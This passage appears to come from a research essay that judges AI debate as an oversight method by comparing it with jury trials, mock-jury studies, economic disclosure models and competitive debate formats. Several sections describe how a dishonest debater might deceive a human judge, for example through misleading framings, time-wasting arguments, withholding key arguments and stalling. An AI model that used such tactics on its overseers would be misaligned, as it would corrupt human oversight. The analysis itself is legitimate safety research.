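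The fall is not evidence that courts have improved. The Registry often learns of cases late, and its count for 2024 has already risen from 147 to 158. A single scandal can also change a year's total. In 2022, Cook County, Illinois, had 99 drug exonerations in cases where a police sergeant and his officers had planted drugs and weapons. Many of the people exonerated in any year were convicted decades earlier, so even a complete count would combine court errors from several periods. There is also no suitable number to divide the count by to get an error rate, because investigators have re-examined only a small and unusual selection of convictions. Of the exonerations in the 2024 report, 63% involved organisations or prosecutors' units that specialise in wrongful convictions, and 58% were for homicide.

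The Registry also lists factors that contributed to each conviction. According to the excerpt on Levy's blog (2026), official misconduct was a factor in 72% of the 2025 exonerations. In 55 of the 97 cases, officials had failed to disclose evidence that favoured the defence, and in 42 they had tampered with witnesses. False or misleading forensic evidence was a factor in 40%, and in 32% no crime had occurred. In the 2024 report, perjury or false accusation was a factor in 72% of that year's cases, inadequate legal defence in 33%, mistaken identification by witnesses in 26%, and false confessions in 15%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because most cases involve several factors.

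Death-row cases show a similar pattern. At least 144 of 202 death-row exonerations since 1973 involved misconduct by prosecutors, according to a Death Penalty Information Center count reported in Davis Vanguard's *More Than 600 Death Penalty Cases Overturned because of Prosecutorial Misconduct* (2026).

These percentages do not measure how much each factor raises the risk of error, because that also depends on how often the factor occurs in correct convictions. The list also has no category for juries that heard sound evidence but reasoned badly about it. Poor reasoning in the jury room seldom leaves proof, whereas a hidden police report can be found years later. Exonerations are therefore better evidence about how false information gets into a trial than about how well juries weigh what they hear.

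Sherman Townsend was convicted in 1998 after a trial failed to expose his accuser's lie. The accuser had told police he was certain he saw Townsend running from a burgled house in Minneapolis. There was no physical evidence against Townsend, and the people in the house could not identify him. He turned down a plea deal and went to trial. He later met his accuser in prison, who admitted that he had committed the burglary himself and had named Townsend to confuse the police. AI debate rests on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, but Townsend could not refute this lie even though he knew it was false. The Registry also lists inadequate legal defence as a factor in the case, so a better lawyer might have done more with the same facts.

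### Guilty pleas

According to Gross and colleagues, about 95% of American felony convictions come from plea bargains rather than trials. The defendant admits guilt in return for some concession, usually at a routine hearing where neither side presents evidence. No jury weighs competing arguments, so a wrongful conviction by plea is not an example of debate misleading a fact-finder.

About a quarter of the nearly 3,300 exonerations that the National Registry of Exonerations had listed at one recent count involved guilty pleas. Drug cases account for a large part of these. In November 2015, the Registry found guilty pleas in only 10% of exonerations for non-drug crimes (156 of 1,543), though the figure was 25% among people who had falsely confessed.

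Guilty pleas could account for a much larger share of all wrongful convictions than of known exonerations. In Harris County, Texas, well over a hundred people pleaded guilty to possessing drugs before laboratory tests showed that they had none. The errors emerged because the county tests seized material even after a guilty plea, which few places do. The National Registry of Exonerations (2015) expected thousands more false drug convictions to emerge if every county did the same.

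However, trials also affect pleas, because defendants bargain with a possible verdict in mind. Texas courts twice convicted Kerry Max Cook of murder and sentenced him to death. After winning the right to another trial, he accepted a plea deal in 1999 in exchange for immediate release. Two months later, DNA tests linked another man to the evidence, and in 2024 the state's highest criminal court ruled that Cook was innocent. His last conviction came from a plea, but his earlier trials had given him good reason to fear another jury's verdict.

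### Why a wrongful-conviction rate is not an error rate

Even a perfect count of wrongful convictions would not show how accurate fact-finders are. Suppose fact-finders convict 85% of guilty defendants and 20% of innocent ones. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 defendants when prosecutors charge mostly guilty people and when only half the people they charge are guilty.

| | 800 guilty, 200 innocent | 500 guilty, 500 innocent |
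|---|---|---|
| Guilty people convicted | 680 | 425 |
| Innocent people convicted | 40 | 100 |
| Innocent share of those convicted | 5.6% (40 of 720) | 19% (100 of 525) |
| Correct verdicts | 84% | 82.5% |
| Correct verdicts if everyone were convicted | 80% | 50% |

The fact-finders are equally good at telling guilt from innocence in both columns, but the share of convictions that are wrong more than triples when the proportion of guilty defendants falls from 80% to 50%. Their overall accuracy hardly changes, going from 84% to 82.5%. Convicting everyone without hearing any evidence would be right 80% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, so the fact-finders' advantage over that approach grows from four points to 32.5.

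A court can have a low wrongful-conviction rate and still get most of its verdicts wrong. Suppose a very cautious court tries 1,000 defendants, 800 of them guilty, and convicts 10% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent. Only two of the 82 people it convicts (2.4%) are innocent. But it also acquits 720 guilty people, so 72% of its verdicts are wrong.

Spencer's estimates resemble the first column of the table. His two error rates, together with the juries' overall conviction rate of just under 70%, imply that about 73% of the defendants were guilty. They also imply that juries reached the right verdict about 83% of the time, compared with about 73% if they had convicted everyone.

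AI debate has no equivalent of a wrongful-conviction rate, because neither answer has a presumption in its favour and one wrong choice counts the same as another. In an experiment where one debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, half the debaters are defending something false by design. In training, that proportion should change as the system learns which answers win. The proportion of defendants who are guilty depends on whom the police arrest, whom prosecutors charge and who accepts a plea. The 4.1% estimate for death sentences therefore doesn't imply that AI debate would pick the wrong answer about 4% of the time. Spencer's 87% ceiling does measure accuracy, but only for particular juries and cases, under a rule that tells jurors to acquit when in doubt.

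### How much of the objection survives

Wrongful convictions show that a contest between motivated opponents does not guarantee the truth. They also undermine weaker arguments, such as BlueDot Impact's appeal to public trust in juries, because people have kept trusting juries despite thousands of known mistakes.

Whether AI debate is a good way to supervise AI systems depends on the alternatives, so these studies don't show that it would be a bad one. If juries are wrong 13% of the time, they are worse than a procedure that is wrong 5% of the time and better than one that is wrong 30% of the time. None of the studies compares adversarial trials with another way of deciding the same cases. AI debate would need to be compared with having people score a system's answers unaided or after hearing from a single adviser.

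A defender of AI debate could also point out that most convictions never went through a contested trial. This is a fair reply to anyone who cites the Registry's total, but it barely weakens the other evidence, because nearly all of the death sentences that Gross and colleagues studied, and every verdict in Spencer's data, followed jury trials.

The evidence about hidden documents is more useful to defenders of AI debate. A defence lawyer cannot challenge evidence that the prosecution has concealed. Many wrongful convictions therefore began when the prosecution failed to share information, before the jury heard the case. AI debate would avoid this problem only if both debaters could see the same evidence, as they did in the MNIST experiment.

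### When one mistake is too many

A critic could accept all of this and still object that if one wrong decision about an advanced AI system could be catastrophic, even the best available method may be too unreliable to use. If judges have a 4% chance of error on each decision and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 decisions is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. With a 0.1% chance of error on each decision, it is still almost 10%. A debater that had learned to exploit a bias could raise the risk further.

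Gross and colleagues thought it all but certain that several of the 1,320 people executed since 1977 were innocent. They believed the number was well below the 50 or more that their 4.1% rate would imply, because courts and officials tend to move doubtful cases off death row. Later review can therefore catch many mistakes before they become irreversible, though it misses some. But in capital cases this review often takes a decade or more, and an AI developer may have to act on an answer much sooner.

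The critic's point applies equally to any other supervision method with the same error rate, so it gives no reason to prefer such a method to debate. It is a good reason to limit how much depends on a single verdict. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes those that depend on value judgements. This makes the judges' task easier, though sabotaged research could still do serious harm. Random mistakes may average out over training, but once people act on a system's answers, a later correct answer may not undo the damage from a wrong one.

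## Can lay jurors tell which of two opposing experts is right?

We can learn little from exonerations about how well jurors weigh evidence, but psychologists have studied this directly. They give participants acting as jurors (mock jurors) different versions of the same case and compare their verdicts. These experiments are the closest human test of the comparison in OpenAI's 2018 blog post, in which experts explain a dispute to people who lack their knowledge.

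Juries often hear from experts. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) cites a survey of 529 American civil trials in which 86% included expert testimony, with an average of nearly four experts per trial. Trials seldom have a known correct answer, and most mock trials don't have one either, so researchers tend to vary the quality of an expert's research, which they control, and test whether jurors notice. This is slightly different from testing whether jurors can tell which expert is right, since a badly designed study can still reach a true conclusion.

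### Two ways to doubt an expert

Suppose an expert describes an experiment to a jury, and an opposing expert then criticises the testimony. In one version of the case, the experiment is sound. In another, it has no control group, which is a comparison group that doesn't receive the treatment. Jurors show sensitivity if the criticism leads them to discount the flawed research more than the sound research, and general scepticism if they discount both equally. These invented ratings, out of 10, show the difference.

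| | Sound research | Flawed research |
|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 7 | 7 |
| Opposing expert makes jurors sensitive | 7 | 4 |
| Opposing expert makes jurors sceptical | 5 | 5 |

The improvement in jurors' judgement is

(S₁ − F₁) − (S₀ − F₀),

where S and F are the average ratings of sound and flawed research, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the conditions with and without an opposing expert. The result is 3 for the sensitive jurors and 0 for the sceptical ones. An experiment that used only flawed research would record a lower rating in both cases and could not tell them apart.

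AI debate needs judges who are sensitive to the quality of each debater's argument. A judge who trusts both debaters less must still choose one, and will probably choose whichever answer seemed more likely before the debate.

### Help from cross-examination and opposing experts

*Daubert* is a leading US Supreme Court ruling on scientific evidence. According to Levett, in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, the court in that case thought opposing experts were an effective safeguard against junk science. A lawyer can also expose a flaw in an expert's testimony through cross-examination.

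Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999), in *Reasoning about scientific evidence*, studied a case in which an employee alleged a hostile work environment. They varied the quality of an experiment described by an expert witness, as well as cues that a juror could use without understanding the experiment, such as whether other scientists generally accepted the research. A juror who relied on those cues might look discerning and still miss a serious flaw in the method.

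Kovera later reviewed her research in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* and concluded that cross-examination and opposing experts help jurors see flaws only some of the time. One possible reason is that lawyers, who also struggle to evaluate scientific research, may not spot the flaws themselves, and so may not know what to ask or that they should call their own expert. This would be less of a problem in AI debate, where the opponent should know as much as the debater making the claim.

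However, a well-informed opponent may not be enough to help jurors notice flawed research. In another experiment, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the research behind a defence expert's testimony was either sound or flawed. Some read no opposing testimony, some read a standard prosecution expert, and others read a prosecution expert who addressed the defence expert's methods. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony but no better at noticing flaws. Jurors also returned more guilty verdicts when an opposing expert testified, whether or not that expert discussed the methods and whether or not the defence expert's research was sound.

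The prosecution expert who criticised the methods did what AI debate asks of an honest debater, yet jurors treated good and bad research alike. This is a serious problem for the courtroom comparison. The jurors' scepticism also harmed defendants with sound research on their side, who were more likely to be convicted once someone attacked that research.

Levett ran three studies to find out why the safeguard had failed. She noted that people can learn to judge scientific quality in more sophisticated ways, which supports Irving and Askell's hope of training judges for AI debate.

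An experiment on forensic evidence had a more encouraging result. Its 155 mock jurors considered a sexual assault case that included invalid testimony about a hair comparison. When a defence expert explained the limits of the first expert's conclusions, jurors understood those limits better and returned more not-guilty verdicts. Instructions from the trial judge had no effect on verdicts. Because the hair testimony was invalid, the change in verdicts does not show whether jurors would still trust a sound analysis after the same kind of criticism. The criticism may also have been easier to understand than one about research design, since jurors do not need to know how to design an experiment to understand that a hair comparison proves less than the witness claimed.

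Some jurors are better at this than others. McAuliff, in *Juror need for cognition and sensitivity to methodological flaws in expert evidence*, studied people who had reported for jury duty in South Florida. In his first study, 252 of them read a 15-page summary of a hostile work environment case. In it, an expert described her own research on how viewing sexualised material affected men's behaviour towards women. McAuliff varied the soundness of her methods. He was interested in jurors' "need for cognition", which is how much a person seeks out and enjoys hard thinking. In a related experiment, mock jurors with a high need for cognition were more likely to find for the plaintiff, and rated the expert's research more highly, when it included a control group. Their sensitivity to the research method did not come from hearing an opposing expert. The result suggests that selecting judges for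 AI debate could matter as much as training them.

### When jurors cannot follow the testimony

Cooper and colleagues studied how jurors respond to testimony that is hard to understand. They showed 54 mock jurors a one-hour video of an invented lawsuit, in which the plaintiff claimed he had developed cancer after working with PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. The defence admitted the exposure, so the only question was whether PCBs had caused the illness. All the evidence on that question came from two professors, one for each side.

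The researchers gave the plaintiff's expert either outstanding or moderate credentials and had him testify in either plain or technical language. The plain version mentioned liver damage, while the technical one referred to "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed the same information. The defence expert always had impressive credentials and always spoke technically.

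| Plaintiff's expert | Jurors who found for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, outstanding credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, moderate credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, outstanding credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, moderate credentials | 83% | 70% |

When the expert spoke technically, his credentials made a large difference. When he spoke plainly, jurors tended to favour him more if his credentials were weaker, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cooper and colleagues concluded that jurors judge the content of testimony when they can follow it and rely on credentials when they can't.

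The verdicts are weaker evidence for this than they look. Cooper and colleagues reported a significant difference between 91% and 64% (p = .001), but the groups were so small that these percentages correspond to about 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. Fisher's exact test, which they said they used, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.18 for those counts, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. The probability estimates support their conclusion better, because credentials alone moved the average from 49% to 96%.

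Poor memory doesn't seem to explain the result, because jurors could remember what an expert had said without being able to assess it. They correctly answered an average of 7.3 out of ten true-or-false questions, compared with the five expected from guessing, and their scores did not differ between conditions.

The experiment can't show that credentials led jurors to the wrong answer, because nobody knew whether PCBs had caused the fictional plaintiff's cancer. Trusting the better-qualified expert is often sensible for someone who cannot follow the argument. But in AI debate, two copies of one model have the same qualifications, so a judge who cannot follow the argument would need some other shortcut. Cooper and colleagues wondered whether jurors would turn to an expert's posture, smile or clothing. In a written debate, the equivalents might be fluency and confidence, which a dishonest debater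 can show as easily as an honest one.

### Do opposing advocates find more evidence?

Jurors also depend on what the advocates present. The main alternative to an adversarial trial is an inquisitorial one, in which a neutral official leads the search for evidence. Supporters of adversarial trials have long argued that partisans search harder than a neutral official would.

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied how 104 first-year law students, acting as lawyers, gathered and presented evidence about a tavern fight. One man had knocked his friend to the floor, and the friend had stabbed him with a piece of glass. The case turned on whether the stabbing was self-defence. Students bought facts in five rounds, at a price that rose with each purchase, and then chose which ones to pass on to the fact-finder.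 The researchers told half of the students to help a client win and the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also set the share of facts that favoured the client at 25%, 50% or 75%.

Partisan lawyers searched harder than neutral ones only when the facts were against them. When 25% of the facts favoured their side, they bought 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral lawyers. The difference was not significant when the facts were balanced or favourable. Pairs of partisans also did not give the fact-finder more information in total, as every type of pair passed on between 18 and 20 different facts on average.

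The pairs of lawyers differed in the balance of facts they presented. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of facts that favoured one client, then the percentage that favoured the other side. Where only one lawyer was partisan, the first number refers to that lawyer's client.

| Facts found | Presented by two neutral lawyers | Presented by one partisan and one neutral lawyer | Presented by two partisans |
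|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | about 50–50 | 60–40 | about 50–50 |
| 25–75 | about 25–75 | about 33–67 | about 36–64 |

Having two partisan lawyers made the weaker case look stronger than it was. The lawyer with unfavorable facts kept searching, collected more favorable ones and left out the rest. Lind and colleagues pointed out that this extra searching could help by partly correcting early evidence that was unrepresentative, but that it distorted the picture when the early evidence was accurate.

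In AI debate, a debater defending a false answer may therefore have the stronger reason to search. In the experiment, the better-supported side's lead shrank from 50 percentage points to 28, and a careless judge is more likely to get a close case wrong. Lind and colleagues didn't measure verdicts, so they couldn't say how often the narrower lead would have misled anyone.

Their results do support having an opponent. Partisans shared almost nothing that hurt their own client, however bad the facts were. A judge who heard from only one of them, as in consultancy, would have heard a nearly one-sided case.

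The students could hide facts but not change them, whereas real lawyers can influence what witnesses say. In two experiments, with 52 and 51 people, witnesses watched a film of a fight and then spoke to either a partisan or a neutral lawyer. When they testified a week after watching it, those who had spoken to partisan lawyers tended to favour the lawyer's client, and their testimony affected how other people saw the facts. But partisan lawyers who scored low on a measure of manipulativeness often obtained testimony that hurt their own clients. AI debaters who quote from the same fixed document can't influence testimony this way, because there are no witnesses.

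### When competition brings out the truth

Economists have studied the same question with mathematical models. In an influential 1986 paper, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts asked when competition between self-interested parties gives a decision-maker all the relevant information. The parties in their model can be vague but cannot lie. As *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) explains, any set of possibilities a party names must include the true one.

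Suppose a seller knows that a car's quality is 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 but says only, truthfully, that it is "at least 4". A sceptical buyer assumes the worst and treats the car as a 4, so the seller does better by proving that it is a 7. The same reasoning applies to any car better than the worst, so the buyer learns the truth from one seller, without competition. This works only if the buyer knows what the seller wants and what the seller could have revealed.

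A naive buyer might hear "at least 4" as "probably about 7", and the owner of a car that is really a 4 can exploit this. But a rival who wants the price to be low will prove that the car is a 4, and if the car is a 9, the seller will prove it. Whatever the quality, somebody gains by revealing it, so the buyer learns the truth without needing to be skeptical. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can have this effect when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Otherwise, it may not protect an unsophisticated decision-maker.

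*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) sets out a version with two possible decisions, a⁺ and a⁻. The decision-maker wants a⁺ when the true state θ is above zero and a⁻ when it is below zero. The first party is biased towards a⁺ and prefers it whenever θ is above some threshold τ₁, which is less than zero. If that party is the only source of information, the decision-maker can go wrong only when

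τ₁ < θ < 0,

because elsewhere the two of them want the same thing. A second party who prefers a⁻ whenever θ is below zero will prove the truth in exactly those cases. Adding this opponent therefore never makes the decision-maker worse off in the model, and makes them better off whenever the first party alone would sometimes have misled them.

AI debate meets one condition of these models better than most trials do. Its zero-sum reward makes the debaters' interests completely opposed, so one of them always gains if the judge learns the truth. Using two copies of one AI model should also help meet another condition, that the party who gains from the truth can prove it. According to *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), most earlier models assume that all informed parties have the same information. In that paper's model, parties may have different information, or none. Silence is then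 hard to interpret, because a silent party may be hiding something or may have nothing to reveal.

The ban on lying is harder to meet, because debaters can write false sentences. Economists have modelled parties who can lie but suffer some penalty for it. In these models the decision-maker can still learn the truth, but only by holding rather strange beliefs, such as that a party who does something unexpected is deliberately damaging its own case. In some other models, competition reduces how much the parties reveal.

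Milgrom and Roberts's result also depends on the decision-maker understanding the proof. In the car example, the buyer sees the number 4 and knows what it means. The jurors in Cooper and colleagues' study heard all of the plaintiff's evidence, but when it was in technical language, they relied on the speaker's credentials. Even an opponent with every reason to reveal the truth still has to put it in a form the judge can understand.

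### Contest or neutral investigator?

Even where a contest works, a neutral investigator might do better. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares an adversarial fact-finder, who relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, with an inquisitorial one, who averages all the evidence. Neither was better in every case.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose each measurement of some quantity is equally likely to land anywhere within 10 units of the true value. One side takes n measurements and presents the highest, the other takes m and presents the lowest, and the fact-finder chooses the midpoint. On average, the midpoint will be wrong by

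5 × [(n − 1)/(n + 1) − (m − 1)/(m + 1)].

If both sides take nine measurements, the midpoint has an average error of zero and is slightly more precise than the mean of all 18 (a standard error of about 1.28 units against 1.36). If one side takes nine and the other takes one, the midpoint is four units too high on average, while the mean of all ten has no such bias. The contest works well in this example only when both sides search equally hard. Self-play is meant to keep AI debaters evenly matched, but in court a rich company may face someone who can barely afford a lawyer.

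Unequal opponents can sometimes help the fact-finder, though. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin found that an adversarial procedure was strictly better in his model than an inquisitorial one, even when the arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as the parties. For example, suppose a chemical is equally likely to have caused an illness or not. If it did not, the company that makes it would find proof 80% of the time. If it did, the patient would find proof 40% of the time. When neither side produces proof, there is a 75% chance that the chemical caused the illness, because the company would have been more likely to find proof if it were right than the patient would if the patient were right. A fact-finder who rules for the patient whenever this happens will be wrong in 10% of all cases. An investigator who finds the proof 60% of the time, whichever way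 it points, learns nothing from a failed search and has to guess, and so will be wrong in 20% of all cases.

In this example, the contest has an advantage only if one party is more likely to find proof, and the fact-finder knows which party that is and draws the right conclusion from its silence. Shin's theory predicts that adversarial and inquisitorial decision-makers will respond differently when the decisive facts never come out. Block and Parker (2000) tested that prediction with laboratory data in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*. A difference between the two groups would not by itself show that either was reaching the right answers.

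### What remains of the claim about lay judges

Critics of mock-jury research often object that participants read short summaries, decide alone and have nothing at stake. Some of these features make the experiments less like trials but more like AI debate, where the judge may well be one person reading a transcript. Cooper and colleagues were unsure whether deliberation would help their jurors. Discussion might make them realise they had relied on credentials, or it might lead those who had followed the evidence to give way to those who had not.

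The scripted testimony matters more, because neither expert could find out what had confused a juror and explain it again. Cooper and colleagues left out cross-examination, and the opposing expert in the transcript experiment had a fixed text, so the criticism was only as clear as the researchers had made it. In AI debate, the exchange should continue until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle, as it did in Irving and Askell's informal debate about quantum computing. Jurors given two prepared testimonies do not reach that point, so their mistakes are only modest evidence against AI debate.

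The experiments do not support AI debate either, since none of them shows that jurors chose the right expert because of the arguments. The hair-comparison experiment comes closest, because the first expert's testimony was invalid and the second expert helped jurors see its limits. This makes it plausible that the opposing side can sometimes help a lay judge. BlueDot Impact makes the stronger claim that juries are real-world evidence for judging debates on complex subjects. That claim has much less support, because an expert who criticised the other side's methods made jurors doubt sound research as much as flawed research.

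## Do debate tournaments reward truth or tactics?

The mock jurors in those experiments had no practice at judging arguments, whereas tournament judges have plenty and follow written rules. Competitive debate might therefore seem a better guide to AI debate than trials are. Critics object that tournaments teach clever people to win without being right. How fair this criticism is depends partly on the format, because a tactic that wins rounds in one format may not help in another.

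### Policy debate

Policy debate is an American format in which teams of two argue about the same broad resolution for a whole year. The affirmative team proposes a specific policy that fits the resolution, and the negative team argues that this policy would do more harm than good. Each team argues the affirmative in some rounds and the negative in others. Each debater gives an eight-minute "constructive" speech, answers the other team's questions for three minutes, and later gives a five-minute rebuttal. Debaters may introduce new arguments only in the constructive speeches.

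*The Wild World of Policy Debate*, the transcript of a talk by someone who competed for about four years in high school, describes how people win under these rules. Judges must set aside their preconceptions about what is true or good. They and the debaters take notes on each argument and the replies to it. If a team doesn't answer a denial of one of its claims, the denial stands, even if the judge thinks it is silly. In the speaker's example, one team proposes a plan to prevent extinction, and the other replies that extinction would be good. If the first team doesn't answer this reply, it loses, because its own case says that the plan prevents extinction.

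Since a dropped argument counts as conceded, debaters try to make more arguments than their opponents can answer. They practise speaking extremely fast, and they email their written evidence to the other team, which makes the speeches easier to follow. They make some arguments only to use up the other team's time. One such argument was that communication is impossible, because every message needs a confirmation and every confirmation needs another. It took 30 seconds to read, and a confused opponent might spend a minute on it, though a good team would dismiss it in five seconds.

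At those speeds, an eight-minute speech can fit 16 such arguments. Opponents who need a minute to answer each one can answer only eight in a speech of the same length, leaving the other eight unanswered, while those who need five seconds each can answer all 16 in 80 seconds. The tactic therefore works much better against people who don't recognise the arguments.

Debaters also try to make arguments that the judge will understand and their opponents won't. They start vaguely and explain what they meant in the rebuttals, when the other team can no longer introduce new arguments. The speaker once included a sentence saying that people enjoy failing to get what they want. If the other team missed it, the speaker could later say that team had conceded that it enjoyed failing, and so did not really want to save the world.

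Teams adapt to their judges too. Before a tournament, they rank the available judges, and software assigns them judges they ranked highly when possible. A judge who already knows a team's arguments needs less explanation. AI debaters don't pick their judges, but they could learn similar habits if they train against the same judge for long enough.

This is one person's account, given to entertain housemates. It shows how far capable people will go to exploit a scoring rule when they have a year to prepare, but not how often these tactics decided rounds.

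### British Parliamentary debate

The World Universities Debating Championship uses British Parliamentary debate, a format with four teams. Teams learn the motion and their positions shortly before the round, so they can't spend months preparing.

WUDC's manual discourages several tactics that succeed in policy debate. Speakers earn no credit simply for making more arguments, and a speech too fast to follow can't persuade the judge. Judges should ignore technical material that a speaker doesn't explain, even if they understand it, because an ordinary intelligent voter wouldn't understand it.

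Dropped arguments also matter in this format, but they don't automatically win. An unanswered argument keeps the strength it had when the speaker made it, and judges weigh it against everything else in the round. Even if a team builds its whole case on a wildly implausible argument, the other side should rebut it rather than expect the judge to.

Judges must even set aside their own standards for good policy. Suppose the motion is to invade North Korea, and the opposition argues well that war is always wrong, whatever its practical benefits. Until the government teams answer that argument, their claims about those benefits carry little weight, even with a judge who privately cares only about consequences. Judges rely on their own reasoning mainly when teams had no chance to answer each other. They then estimate how well an argument would have survived a reply. WSDC, the world championship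 for school teams, also asks judges to decide as ordinary intelligent voters and to assess the round as a whole.

The contrast between the two formats suggests that judging rules affect which tactics work. The comparison isn't controlled, because the formats also differ in preparation time and use of written evidence. But it is useful to designers of AI debate, who can choose the rules and need to know how skilled debaters will respond to them.

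### Why win rates don't settle the question

Counting how often the true side wins would be a difficult way to find out whether tournaments reward truth, even for motions that have a true side. When organisers draw sides by lot, two equally good teams will each win about half their rounds against each other, whether or not truth helps.

How often the true side wins depends on the motions and the judges. WUDC asks judges to set aside their opinions partly because one side would otherwise find it much harder to win. If judges manage this, and organisers choose motions with good arguments on both sides, the true side should win about half the time by design. That result would not show that truth has no advantage in an argument, just as a close finish in a handicap race does not show that the runners are equally fast.

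A lopsided record would also be hard to interpret, because one side may win more often by speaking last or having less to prove. In policy debate, the negative wins if the affirmative establishes nothing, so negative teams can argue that knowledge is impossible. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving and colleagues expected that speaking order might matter in AI debate as well. They suggested running two debates on each question with the order reversed, or giving one debater a head start, as Go gives the second player 6.5 extra points.

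Agreement among judges would not show that they had found the truth. Policy debate uses three or five judges for important rounds, and all five could vote for a team because its opponents never answered its false claim.

### What an Elo rating would hide

Differences in skill can make the effect of truth even harder to see. The speaker in *The Wild World of Policy Debate* became known for an argument based on psychoanalysis, and recalled using it in every round and winning 95% of them. Psychoanalysis is unlikely to have been the right response to nearly everything the other teams said. A simpler explanation is that the speaker was much better than most opponents. The talk describes about four levels of skill in high-school debate, each consistently beating the one below.

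The Elo rating system, best known from chess, converts the gap between two ratings into a chance of winning. As an illustration, suppose that defending the true side is worth 50 rating points. If the honest side has rating H and the dishonest side has rating D, the honest side wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − H − 50)/400)).

Against an equal opponent, the honest side wins 57% of rounds, compared with 50% without the truth advantage. Against an opponent 200 points stronger, it wins 30%, compared with 24%. Truth helps by about the same amount in both cases, but a dishonest debater who is 200 points stronger still wins most rounds.

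The last column of the table shows how often the true side would win if a lot decided which team had to defend it.

| Skill gap between the teams | Honest side is weaker | Honest side is stronger | True side's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 200 points | 30% | 81% | 55% |
| 400 points | 12% | 93% | 52% |

If the stronger debater wins 95% of rounds, the rating gap is about 510 points, and the true side would win 51% of rounds on average. A researcher could easily conclude from such uneven matches that truth made no difference, even though it was worth 50 rating points in every round.

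If self-play keeps AI debaters evenly matched, honest answers with the same truth advantage would win about 571 of every 1,000 debates. About 43% of verdicts would be wrong, which would be a poor record if someone had to act on each one. But a steady advantage of this size could still push a model towards honesty, because training rewards whatever wins more often. It wouldn't push a tournament team in the same way, because the team can't switch to the true side.

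Even when debaters are matched, the truth may not have the advantage. If lying were worth 50 Elo points, lies would win 57% of matched debates, and training would encourage them. The advantage could also change as debaters improve. A commenter on *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, a forum post that compares AI debate with public discourse and markets, predicted that very capable debaters would find it about as easy to convince people of a falsehood as of the truth on complex questions. That would shrink the 50 points in the Elo example to zero. Researchers need questions with known answers to measure the advantage, and *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes hiring half of New York University's debate team for one such experiment.

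### Is it easier to attack than to defend?

Drawing on policy debate, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger worried that attacking and defending may not be equally hard in AI debate, and that the same may be true of building a case and tearing one down. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's debate research in late 2019, reports his concern and notes that this is a known phenomenon in policy debate.

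The talk on policy debate gives an example of a related imbalance. A debater defines happiness as the absence of suffering and concludes that extinction would bring the greatest possible happiness. This takes a few seconds to say, but explaining why the definition is wrong takes longer. If false arguments are often shorter than their refutations, that casts doubt on AI debate's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

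Barnes and colleagues found something similar. Dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack this framework than when they presented their own case. The researchers therefore wanted both debaters to present a case and attack the other's, making their moves at the same time. This stops either debater from gaining an advantage from their role, but it doesn't make refutations any shorter.

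*The limits of AI safety via debate* raised a broader objection that doesn't rely on tournaments. Debaters want to win, so they may choose a simple false explanation over a true one that takes too long to explain. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that an equally capable opponent can keep pointing out what the simple explanation leaves out until the judge is ready to hear a complete alternative. The paper's author later added that Shah had mostly talked them out of their criticisms. The two agreed that AI debate depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which was also Irving and colleagues' starting point.

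Shah's reply applies to several policy debate tactics. An opponent with the same knowledge should recognise a time-wasting argument and dismiss it quickly. A debater should also find it harder to hide an argument from a copy of itself. If a debater did save the real argument for the end, the judge's opinion would change sharply in the last few statements. Irving and colleagues proposed detecting this by asking judges for their opinion during the debate. They said the method isn't working if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end.

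Policy debate also offers some evidence that knowledge helps an opponent expose deception. Debaters save time by reading out only the highlighted words of a quotation, which can change its meaning. One debater had written some arguments at a summer debate camp that other teams later used. The debater knew exactly where the highlighting reversed what the source had said, and could win by reading out the original.

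However, most teams let heavily cut quotations pass. According to the speaker, everyone knew these weren't real evidence, but nobody minded because both sides used them. A debater who can expose a deception may therefore let it pass if exposing it takes up time and the judge may not reward it. Such incentives aren't unique to tournament culture. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* found that even a very simple mathematical model of AI debate gives debaters reasons to confuse the judge or stall to avoid losing.

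### Answering everything or finding one flaw

AI debate's one-flaw rule more directly counters the tactic of making too many arguments. If Bob makes 16, Alice can spend all her time on the worst one. Each extra argument gives her another target, so Bob has a reason to make fewer and better ones.

This protection works only if Alice can find the flaw. Bob could switch to a single obfuscated argument, and Buhl and colleagues say their safety case still needs a solution to that problem.

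The one-flaw rule may also encourage debaters to attack minor errors instead of the main argument. Suppose Alice correctly recommends Alaska and gives good reasons, but says the flight takes six hours when it takes seven. Bob ignores her reasons and proves she got the flight time wrong. If any flaw is enough to lose, he wins with the worse answer. This would be a bad strategy under the dropped-argument rule, because he would have conceded all her other points.

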